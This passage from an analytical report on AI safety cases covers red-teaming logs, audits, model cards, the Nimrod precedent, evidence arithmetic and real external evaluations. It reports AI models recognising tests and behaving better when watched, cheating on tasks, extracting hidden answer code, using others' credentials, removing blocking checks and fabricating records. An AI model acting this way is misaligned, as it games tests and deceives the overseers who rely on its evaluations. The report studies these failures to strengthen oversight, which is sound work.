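In April, the auditor draws 20 of the 140 findings in the log at random, including F-031, and checks each one. If 14 of the 140 records were false, a random sample of 20 would have about a 90% chance of including at least one. If only one were false, the chance of drawing it would be 14%. The auditor should therefore also check the most serious findings, even if they aren't drawn. Sampling the log can't reveal a finding that nobody entered, so the auditor also compares the log with computing records and asks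 the testers privately what they reported.

The developer then publishes a summary of F-031 in the system card, leaving out the prompt. In June, the developer lets the chatbot open files in a user's online storage. The record lists any change to file handling as a reason to reopen F-031, so the finding is open again and the public claim lapses until testers have tried the attack through files in online storage.

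| Field | Entry for F-031 | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and date | F-031, 3 March | Red team |
| Configuration | C, with the versions of the model, filters, tools and system prompt | Red team |
| Sub-claim affected | The safeguards withstand 40 hours of attack | Red team |
| Attack and effort | Request hidden in a spreadsheet; six hours | Red team |
| Confirmation | Response scored 0.8; attack worked in 7 of 10 repeats | A second tester |
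| Decision | Repair before release; name of the manager responsible | Developer |
| Repair | Spreadsheet filter; new configuration C2 | Developer |
| Retest | Three new testers, 40 hours each, no success | Red team |
| Auditor's check | Attack fails on C2; log matches the testers' accounts | External auditor |
| Publication | Summary in the system card; prompt withheld because it could help attackers | Developer |
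| Reasons to reopen | Any change to the model, filters or file handling; a report of a similar attack | Developer, with the auditor's agreement |
| Status | Closed 20 March; reopened 9 June | Developer |

As with audits, the difficulty is deciding which changes count. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that updates its safeguards every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. They treat the updating process as one of the safeguards and include it in the tests. The developer in the ransomware example could likewise define C as a model, a set of filters and a rule for updating them. The auditor would then check that the developer follows the rule, and only a change the rule doesn't cover would reopen the findings.

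### Other ways to join them

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes audits at three levels. Governance audits examine the company that develops a model, model audits examine the model before release, and application audits examine the products built with it. Auditors at each level use the findings from the others. For instance, if a model audit finds a weakness, an application auditor can check whether it matters in a particular product.

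The three-layered approach covers a situation the ransomware case could easily leave out. Another business might build its own product on the chatbot and give it new instructions or tools, so a claim about C would no longer apply. Auditors can use the approach to decide where to look, but it has no rule for combining their findings into a verdict on a single claim. If the governance audit goes well and the application audit goes badly, someone still has to decide what that means for the release.

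A more modest option is to put Staufer and colleagues' audit card inside the system card, so that readers see the test results and the auditors' working conditions together. Readers still have to judge for themselves whether this evidence shows that the risk is acceptable.

*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes automating more of the work. Each test result would become a "formal safety assertion", a machine-readable record with six fields: the property tested, a description, the metric, the value, the evidence and the context. The evidence field includes a cryptographic hash, a code computed from a file's contents that ties the record to that exact version. If someone changes the file, the hash no longer matches.

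Software then carries the assertions through development by three kinds of rule:

- **Propagation** updates an assertion when a component changes.
- **Aggregation** combines assertions about several components.
- **Dependency** makes one assertion valid only if others are.

Before release, the software checks the resulting network of assertions against a safety policy and blocks the system if it falls short.

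Zhao demonstrates the idea with a chatbot that looks up answers in a collection of documents. The collection starts with 8,000 documents rated 95% accurate, and developers add 2,000 rated 80% accurate. The propagation rule rates the new collection at the weighted average, 92%. After release, monitoring finds that the share of factual errors in the chatbot's answers has risen from 2% to 5%. The policy sets a limit of 3% and requires a return to the previous version above 4%, so the software alerts the engineers and restores that version.

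The simplicity of the rules is also a weakness. The 92% describes the documents as a whole, but if most users ask about the new ones, the accuracy they get could be closer to 80%. Zhao also suggests that when two models vote on an answer, a conservative estimate of their joint robustness is the lower of their two scores, which is 0.6 if they score 0.8 and 0.6. But if the two models never fail on the same attack, both are right only 40% of the time, and a system that needs them to agree would score 0.4. The rule would miss weaknesses like this, which arise only when components are combined.

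Zhao's approach would be most useful for keeping the ransomware case up to date. If the developer changed a filter, the fingerprint would no longer match and the software could reopen F-031 without waiting for someone to notice. A fingerprint can't show that the red team was competent, though, or that the log includes every test. The proposal also includes no external auditor or public document. Zhao suggests adding signed expert reviews for things that are hard to measure, which could give an auditor a role. The chatbot is the only case study, and Zhao presents it as a proof of concept.

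### The Nimrod objection

The main objection to safety cases is that the author starts with the conclusion. A developer that wants to release its chatbot sets out to show that the chatbot is safe, and may look for evidence that supports this, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson (2014), a safety engineer, wrote in a mailing-list discussion that this bias had led to mistakes in most of the published safety cases she had seen. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case without it.

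The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed onto a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. They treated the £400,000 safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the safety case left 40% of the risks open or without proper precautions, including the one that destroyed XV230. None of the crews or engineers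 at the Nimrod's home base had helped write the case, and few knew it existed. He complains that military safety cases in general argued that an aircraft was safe when they should have examined why it might not be.

AI developers could make the same mistake by arguing that "the red team found nothing". As with "it has flown for 30 years", they would be treating a lack of failures as proof of safety without asking how likely a failure was to show up. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases that concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. They argue that engineers consider an aircraft safe because of the decisions made throughout its design, not just because it didn't crash in tests. By that standard, the ransomware case should also cover what the developer did during training to limit the model's knowledge of malware, and what the developer will do after release.

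In his report on the Nimrod crash, Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, although critics sometimes take the crash as evidence against them altogether. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* says that the accident report identified the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the crash. Haddon-Cave's conclusion was narrower. He lists seven factors, including design faults from the 1960s, fuel leaks that people had come to regard as normal, and budget cuts. The Nimrod's safety case was also unusual because BAE Systems wrote it decades after designing the aircraft.

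Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would concentrate on managing risks and stop assuming safety. His 2009 statement on the *Nimrod Review* welcomed the defence ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. But Feakins and colleagues say the ministry rejected risk cases, and the military aviation regulator's manual, the MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, still refers to safety cases. The manual has a chapter on pitfalls that draws on Nimrod. ONR's *Safety cases*, the UK nuclear regulator's guide for inspectors, also has an appendix on the Nimrod accident.

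The Nimrod inquiry is strong evidence that a safety case can give false reassurance, but we can't tell from a single accident how often that happens, or whether the Nimrod would have been safer without a safety case. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that confirmation bias is a credible objection to safety cases. They add that any safety activity faces the question of whether it works and is worth the cost.

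### Who should write the case against?

The usual reply to the objection is that independent reviewers should write the counter-argument. Haddon-Cave cites the safety researcher Tim Kelly, who says a safety case needs someone to write it and someone else to challenge its assumptions. Kelly adds that people with the skill to challenge it are too often missing.

But the Nimrod project already had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. QinetiQ's task manager either signed off BAE Systems' reports or approved their sign-off without reading them, according to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*. Another report in The Independent quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that QinetiQ never acted as the ministry's independent "conscience". The ministry's project team had also failed to properly appoint a safety adviser to audit the case, according to the inquiry summary in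 Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

Auditors can also check the paperwork and overlook the safety argument. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who told the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. An auditor of an AI system could likewise confirm that F-031 has an entry in every field without asking whether 40 hours was a sensible limit.

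Requiring reviewers to write a counter-argument, rather than just sign the report, would make this kind of failure less likely, because it's hard to write a specific case against a report without reading it. For the ransomware claim, the reviewers would make the best case they can that a novice can get serious help from C. They might point out that the testers wrote only in English, or that the estimate of attackers' patience came from five experts who all know one another. The developer would have to answer each point with evidence, narrow the claim or leave the defeater open. The card could then list the open defeaters, so that readers would know which objections the developer hadn't answered.

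The reviewers would need enough access to find their own objections. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and criteria, because an auditor who only confirms the company's chosen tests may miss the same problems the company missed. They would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The same rule would suit reviewers' counter-arguments, since reviewers can misunderstand a system after only a few weeks with it.

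A good counter-argument is most likely to expose selective use of evidence and unfinished work. It might well have helped with the Nimrod, because the fatal risk was among those the safety case had left unresolved. A reviewer who worked through those risks would have had a good chance of noticing it. Reviewers are less likely to find an attack that nobody has invented. They may also come from the same small field as the developer's staff and trust the same tests.

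Lazy reviewers could still write vague objections that apply to any system, and companies could shop for lenient reviewers, as they can for auditors. Even good reviewers can't delay a release unless someone has to act on what they write. A former senior officer told the Nimrod inquiry that staff who wanted promotion once had to concentrate on keeping aircraft safe to fly, but by 2004 had to concentrate on their budgets. An AI developer under pressure from a rival's launch could face a similar conflict. It could agree beforehand to hold back C until every serious defeater is resolved or a named executive accepts the risk in writing.

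## How much more do the three show together than apart?

The value of combining red-teaming, an audit and a model card depends on how the separate results could mislead. An audit adds a lot if the developer might be hiding failed tests, but another round of red-teaming adds almost nothing if the model recognises every test and behaves well in all of them. The developer with the ransomware claim can illustrate both cases.

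The probabilities in these examples are illustrative. To keep the arithmetic short, the examples assume that an acceptable model always passes. The likelihood ratio of a pass then equals the chance that an unsafe model would pass, so a lower ratio is stronger evidence of safety.

### One published pass

Suppose the developer commissions five independent red-team campaigns against its chatbot, and an unsafe model would pass each one half the time. The chance of failing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, so the chance of passing at least one is about 0.97. If the developer publishes a pass whenever it has one and doesn't disclose the failures, a reader learns almost nothing from seeing one pass. A reader who started with even odds that the model is unsafe should still put the chance at 49%.

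Now suppose the system card reports that the model passed five campaigns, and an auditor has confirmed from computing records and interviews that no others were run. An unsafe model would pass all five only 3% of the time. The same reader should then put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 3%.

The developer paid for five campaigns in both cases. The second reader is better off because they know how many there were and how each one ended, which they could learn only from all three practices together.

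Publishing more passes is a poor substitute for the audit. A developer could secretly run ten campaigns and publish five clean ones, and an unsafe model would have a 62% chance of passing at least five of the ten. An auditor with a 70% chance of noticing unreported failures would lower the ratio from 0.62 to about 0.19, which is still about six times the 0.03 that a complete list would give.

These figures assume the worst about the developer. If readers knew that an honest developer had run only one campaign and would have published either result, a pass would have a ratio of 0.5. The audit is therefore most useful to readers with the least reason to trust the developer. The assumption that acceptable models always pass matters less. If they passed each campaign 90% of the time, five audited passes would have a ratio of 0.05 instead of 0.03.

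### A blind spot that every test shares

The five campaigns were independent, so each pass halved the odds that the model was unsafe. Real campaigns may all miss the same thing. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that an unsafe model recognises every test and behaves well throughout. Otherwise, each campaign misses the danger 10% of the time. The chance that an unsafe model passes is then:

- one campaign: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28
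- two campaigns: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.208

A third campaign brings the figure to 0.2008, and no number of campaigns can bring it below 0.2. A developer that overlooked the blind spot would multiply 0.1 by 0.1 for two campaigns and claim a ratio of 0.01, which makes the evidence look about 20 times stronger than it is.

A different kind of evidence can bring the figure below 0.2. Suppose an auditor examines records of what the model did when the company's staff used it for real work, and this check misses an unsafe model half the time, whether or not the model recognises tests. Adding the check to two campaigns cuts the figure from 0.208 to 0.104. For a reader who starts with even odds, the chance that the model is unsafe is about 17% after two campaigns or a thousand, but 9% after two campaigns and the records check.

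The check has to be independent of the blind spot, though. If the auditor reran the red team's tests, the model would recognise those too. Even if the reruns caught half of the unsafe models that the first two campaigns missed by bad luck, the ratio would fall only from 0.208 to 0.204.

The table shows how much depends on the size of the blind spot.

| Chance that an unsafe model recognises every test and behaves well | One campaign | Two campaigns | Unlimited campaigns | Two campaigns and the records check |
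|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.208 | 0.2 | 0.104 |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.406 | 0.4 | 0.203 |

Kaur makes the same point with information theory. If a model follows a single policy whenever it suspects a test, everything the testers see comes through that policy. Under a theorem called the data processing inequality, processing a signal can't add information to it. So however many tests the developer combines, they can't reveal more about the model's safety than that policy does.

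### Can models recognise a test?

Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and current models have a good deal of it. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

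Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, because they asked the models directly. That assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The scores also depend on which records were chosen. All the models tended to judge conversations with Claude models as more like real use, and which model was in the conversation accounted for 11% of the variation in the ratings.

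OpenAI has found that its models get better at detecting evaluations with each generation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Stronger models are quicker to notice made-up data, tools that give inconsistent answers, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular reaction, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. Even replaying real conversations doesn't fully solve this, because the simulated tools can reveal that it is a test. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

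Testers can't rely on a model to say when it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found internal activity that distinguished test prompts from real conversations in all six open-weight models it examined. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign that it suspected a test, and the internal activity poorly predicted which responses would show suspicion. Anthropic reported in June that its Mythos 5 model was often aware of being tested or graded and didn't always say so. A low rate of stated suspicion, like the one in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), is therefore weak evidence that a model took a test for real use.

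### Do models behave differently when they notice?

A model's recognising a test creates a blind spot only if the model then behaves differently, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which researchers added thoughts about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removed them. This changed how often the model acted covertly in one experiment, but in another it had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models.

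A simpler experiment is to tell the model that it is in a test. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of whether models' own values bias their answers, did this and found that the bias fell sharply in almost every model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tried it on a task where Anthropic's models tend to cheat. Adding one sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, "very tentative", and the comparison covers a single task. If the result holds up, a developer can't assume that a new model will react to tests as the last one did, which also makes an older model a doubtful positive control.

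The most relevant evidence for the ransomware claim concerns Claude Opus 4.6. According to the passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with noticing a test and found modest increases in some kinds of bad behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse. The effects on other tests were limited. One interpretation is that the model would help real criminals more readily than the tests suggested. Anthropic offered another, that wondering about a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would also wonder whether a real criminal's request was a test.

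Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae describes a study by two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models wrote that they were being tested in 57% to 84% of test attempts, compared with 5% to 24% of real ones.

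The model's pass rate depended on its guess about the purpose of the test. It passed 61% of the time when it guessed correctly that it should respect the warnings, but only 23% when it thought they were malicious instructions that it should resist. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the tests and the real cases were only roughly matched. But the result also undermines the assumption that an acceptable model always passes, since a model that behaves well at work might misread the test and fail.

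None of these studies gives a value for the 0.2 in the example. They suggest that the blind spot exists for some models and tests, and that its size must be measured again for each new model. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's outputs so often stated that it was being tested.

OpenAI now uses three sources of evidence: fixed tests, monitoring of models during training and real use, and AI agents that search for bad behaviour. It considers the combination more convincing than any one of them, according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*. The agents found models that had used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked them and fabricated records. The agents can't show how often this happens in real use, but monitoring can. Monitoring also comes closest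 to the records check in the example, although models occasionally suspect a test during real work too. An outside auditor would add the most by checking the monitoring records, which the public can't see.

### The audit gap

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that for some claims, no amount of behavioural testing is enough. Its main example is the claim that a model has no hidden objective. A model that has one and conceals it throughout testing produces the same record as a model that never had one. The likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is therefore 1, and more testing can't change it. The 0.2 in the example above represents this kind of model.

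The argument is sound for a model that hides its objective perfectly. If a model sometimes reveals its objective, better tests can catch more of these slips, which would shrink the blind spot without removing it. Seth and Sankarapu say they would change their minds if evaluators began routinely catching hidden objectives from behaviour alone before release.

They also accept that behaviour is good evidence for many narrower claims, such as whether a model has a particular capability or stays within a stated limit on bias. Much of the ransomware claim is this narrow. A simple filter that blocks malware works the same way whether or not the model behind it detects signs of a test. The blind spot matters for the part of the claim that depends on the model's own refusals, and would matter far more if the developer claimed that the model would never try to deceive its users.

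Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if independent parties can't repeat the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true, but they worry that regulators will treat it as better established than it is.

They define the "audit gap" as the difference between the level of access that a law or policy assumes when it accepts certain evidence and the level that independent evaluators can routinely get. They rank access on five levels, from observing behaviour to inspection by a state with legal powers. A law is rated green if evaluators already have enough access, amber if special arrangements with the developer could provide it, and red if the necessary access isn't in use at scale.

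They then rated 21 laws, codes and policies. Seventeen are government or international instruments adopted after 2019. The other four, including a Californian bill that the governor vetoed, are there for comparison. None was green throughout. The best was Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit, which got green for narrow, testable claims and amber for the rest. Sixteen were amber, three were red (four according to the paper's text), and one UN resolution had no rating.

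The ratings are less solid than the argument behind them. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 against the original legal texts. They don't apply their definition consistently. Their table lists the same assumed access, to behaviour and documents, for Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53, but rates the first amber and the second red. They justify the red rating by arguing that behaviour and documents can't support SB-53's claims about catastrophic risk, which is a different test from whether evaluators have the assumed access. They also judged evaluators' access from agreements made in 2024 and 2025, before Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside the companies.

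Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that part of the gap may be deliberate. Many regulators require a company to document its tests and report incidents because nobody could prove the underlying claim. That is reasonable, as long as the company doesn't describe the paperwork as proof that its model has no hidden objective.

### Evidence from inside the model

If behaviour isn't enough, the obvious alternative is to examine the model's internal activity. Seth and Sankarapu propose that developers who already give evaluators early access add three kinds of evidence:

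- A **linear probe** is a simple program that learns to read a particular concept, such as deception, from the model's internal activity.
- **Activation patching** replaces part of that activity with activity from a different prompt. If the model's behaviour changes, that part probably helped to cause it.
- A **before-and-after comparison** checks whether the relevant activity appeared during safety training.

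An independent evaluator would repeat each analysis inside sealed hardware to keep the weights secret. Someone other than the developer would set the pass marks beforehand, and the evaluator would publish the result even if the analysis failed. Each method can mislead on its own, so Seth and Sankarapu want all three to agree.

Two experiments gave encouraging results. In one, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In the other, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Teams with tools for examining the model's internals did much better than a team that had neither those tools nor access to the model's data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the tools.

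For now, the method works best on models much smaller than the leading ones. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and some patching are feasible in sealed hardware for models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights, but they call full patching "aspirational" for models with more than 405 billion. The before-and-after comparison needs the weights from before safety training, which companies may not want to share. A developer could also train a model to satisfy the probe without making it safer.

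Probes don't always work well even on small models. Those that Heidari and colleagues used to detect evaluation awareness did worse than guessing in some parts of some models. The proposed trial also wouldn't establish the hardest claim, that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu would begin with statements such as "the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons", because an evaluator can test those on new prompts. A good result would show that the refusals have an identifiable internal cause.

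Internal evidence is another check that might not share the blind spot. It could be useful even with a high miss rate, since in the example a records check that misses half of all unsafe models still halves the ratio. But nobody yet knows the miss rate of a probe on a leading model that is trying to hide something.

### Numbers or judgement?

A developer could try to turn the whole safety case into a calculation like the ones above, giving every piece of evidence a likelihood ratio and multiplying them to get a final probability that the system is unsafe.

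Kaur, who supplies the formula for a single red-team result, does not go this far. Kaur suggests that a safety case would be unsound if its stated confidence exceeded the most that all its evidence could support, but doubts whether this idea would work for real safety cases, which mix statistics with verbal arguments. Nobody has yet solved how to combine different kinds of evidence, such as a red-team result and an examination of the model's internal workings.

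The inputs are an even bigger problem. The blind-spot example needed four: how often a campaign misses an unsafe model, how likely the model is to recognise every test, how often the records check fails, and whether that check is really independent. Developers could measure the campaign's miss rate with a positive control but almost never report it. Trials with planted flaws could help estimate how often the records check fails. The other two inputs are currently mostly guesswork, so a final figure of "10.4%" would make them look like measurements.

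In practice, developers combine the evidence by judgement. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 makes a series of claims. The first is about what to expect given earlier models and the way Anthropic trained this one, the second is about what the alignment tests found, and the third is that the model couldn't have undermined those tests. The third claim, which includes a discussion of evaluation awareness, is in effect an argument that the blind spot is small. It rests partly on the model's unreliability on complex tasks, and that support will weaken as models improve.

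Judgement can also take account of evidence that nobody planned for. In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", saying it had become less certain after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. It would have been foolish to ignore those incidents just because no one had a likelihood ratio ready for them. But readers can't tell from the ratings whether the estimated risk rose by a tenth or tenfold.

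Rough numbers are still useful for checking a judgement, because they show which uncertainties matter. Suppose the developer in the example isn't sure whether a campaign misses 10% or 20% of the unsafe models that don't recognise tests. With a blind spot of 0.2, two campaigns and the records check give a ratio of 0.104 in the first case and 0.116 in the second, so it would hardly be worth measuring the miss rate more precisely. The size of the blind spot matters much more. With a 10% miss rate, the ratio is 0.03 if the blind spot is 0.05, and 0.2 if it is 0.4. A regulator who wanted the evidence to cut the odds at least tenfold would accept it with the smaller blind spot but not with the larger one.

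The developer should therefore spend its next month on evaluation awareness instead of a third campaign. If it still can't narrow the range, it can list the blind spot as an open defeater in the safety case. The executive who accepts the risk will then at least know which guess the decision depends on.

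## What has happened when developers and outside evaluators tried it?

The ransomware chatbot is imaginary, but in 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and several outside evaluators tried parts of the same process on real models. Evaluators got much better access over the year, but they seldom confirmed that a fix had worked, and developers still controlled much of the evidence behind the published conclusions.

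OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes evaluators who run their own tests on early versions of a model, reviewers who assess OpenAI's methods, and experts who try the model on tasks from their own fields. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. Contract excerpts in the post show that evaluators must get OpenAI's written approval before they publish and must keep the outputs of unreleased models confidential.

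The post also describes an outside review of OpenAI's safety experiments. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as it could, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Outside reviewers spent several weeks on the methods and results and recommended changes. OpenAI then published a list of the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others. The reviewers didn't repeat the experiments, because few organisations outside the big AI companies could have run them.

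### GPT-5.5 and the missing retest

In April 2026, AISI tested the safeguards OpenAI had built to stop ordinary users of GPT-5.5 from getting help with cyberattacks. AISI rated GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks, and it could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. Anthropic had kept Mythos, a model of similar ability, from the general public. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone and relied on its safeguards to refuse dangerous requests from users it hadn't vetted, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

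AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that the launch configuration had blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak in its own external red-teaming campaigns. But AISI could not properly run the tests it needed "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration".

In the ransomware example, finding F-031 went the same way up to the repair, but an external auditor then confirmed that the old attack no longer worked on the new configuration. GPT-5.5 had no such external confirmation. AISI's evidence was about safeguards that OpenAI had since changed, and the evidence about the released safeguards came from OpenAI.

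OpenAI's claim may well be true. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, accepts that the new safeguards may hold, and that OpenAI also monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts. But OpenAI's result covers only known attacks, and AISI had just found a new one within a working day. The next question was how long the same team would need to break the repaired version. Hashim adds that OpenAI had no duty to act on AISI's answer even if AISI had been able to give one.

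The public at least learned about both the jailbreak and the missing check in the week of the release, so anyone deciding whether to trust GPT-5.5 could see which part of the safety claim depended on OpenAI's word.

A month later, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) set out what evaluators should report. They should say whether a test measures the most a model can do, compares it with other models, or checks its safeguards against a particular attack. They should also describe the system they tested, the methods and budget they used, and how they looked for cheating, refusals, leaked questions and deliberate underperformance.

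In OpenAI's examples, these details changed the results substantially. AISI raised the budget in one cyber test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and performance improved by up to 59%. It was still improving at the highest budget, so the score was a lower bound on the model's ability. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people read the transcripts and removed the successes that came from cheating.

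The playbook covers much of what Kaur and Staufer's team want in their templates. It also asks evaluators to say how closely the tested system matches the broader claim, which would have exposed the problem with GPT-5.5. But it doesn't include who retested the system after a repair in its list of details to report, or commit developers to leaving time for a retest.

### METR's reviews of risk reports

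For METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how staff used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR itself calls this the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far.

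METR also reviews developers' risk reports. In February, Anthropic argued, based partly on a survey of staff who used the model, that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's other main objection was that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up AI research a great deal before automating it completely.

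METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, although it found the argument inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed on the risk report's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests had since suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the work, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a major field. A reader who heard only that METR agreed would wrongly think it had accepted Anthropic's argument.

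Some of the evidence that persuaded METR existed only because Opus 4.6 had been on the market for a while, so a review done to decide whether to release the model couldn't have used it.

METR handled the corrections well. Anthropic planned to revise the public document, so METR published one review of the original and another that accounted for the expected changes, and advised readers to use the review of the original. If METR had published only the second review, the public might never have learned how weak the original argument was. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also points out that Anthropic relied heavily on evidence it hadn't published. METR had seen some of that evidence through other work, but didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

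METR studied AI research again from 12 August to 29 October, this time with much deeper access. It examined Anthropic's data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.7 times in its system card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, in line with its criticism of the February survey.

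METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Outsiders could not have discovered this by testing Anthropic's products or reading its public documents.

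But the public can't check METR's conclusions either. Anthropic had the right to redact private information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Infobae reports that METR admits readers have to trust its judgement more than they ideally should. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might slow progress. That analysis would have been useful because METR had seen no significant obstacles for the next 12 months but said it wasn't confident of this.

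Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. As with a redacted system card, readers would want to know which of these reasons applied to each cut.

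### Publishing with the developer's permission

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June shows what an evaluator can achieve under a standard confidentiality agreement. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited written reasoning and updated answers to the questionnaire from the Frontier Risk Report. Having the final version let METR avoid the mismatch that had undermined the GPT-5.5 check. However, METR measured what the model could do and didn't test whether its safeguards worked.

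METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR gave three estimates:

| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
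|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The scoring rule alone makes the highest estimate at least 24 times the lowest. METR published all three estimates and said none was a robust measurement.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. METR's own test had not produced a usable number, so the evaluator relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. METR disclosed that its independent conclusion depended partly on the developer's data, so readers can give the conclusion less weight.

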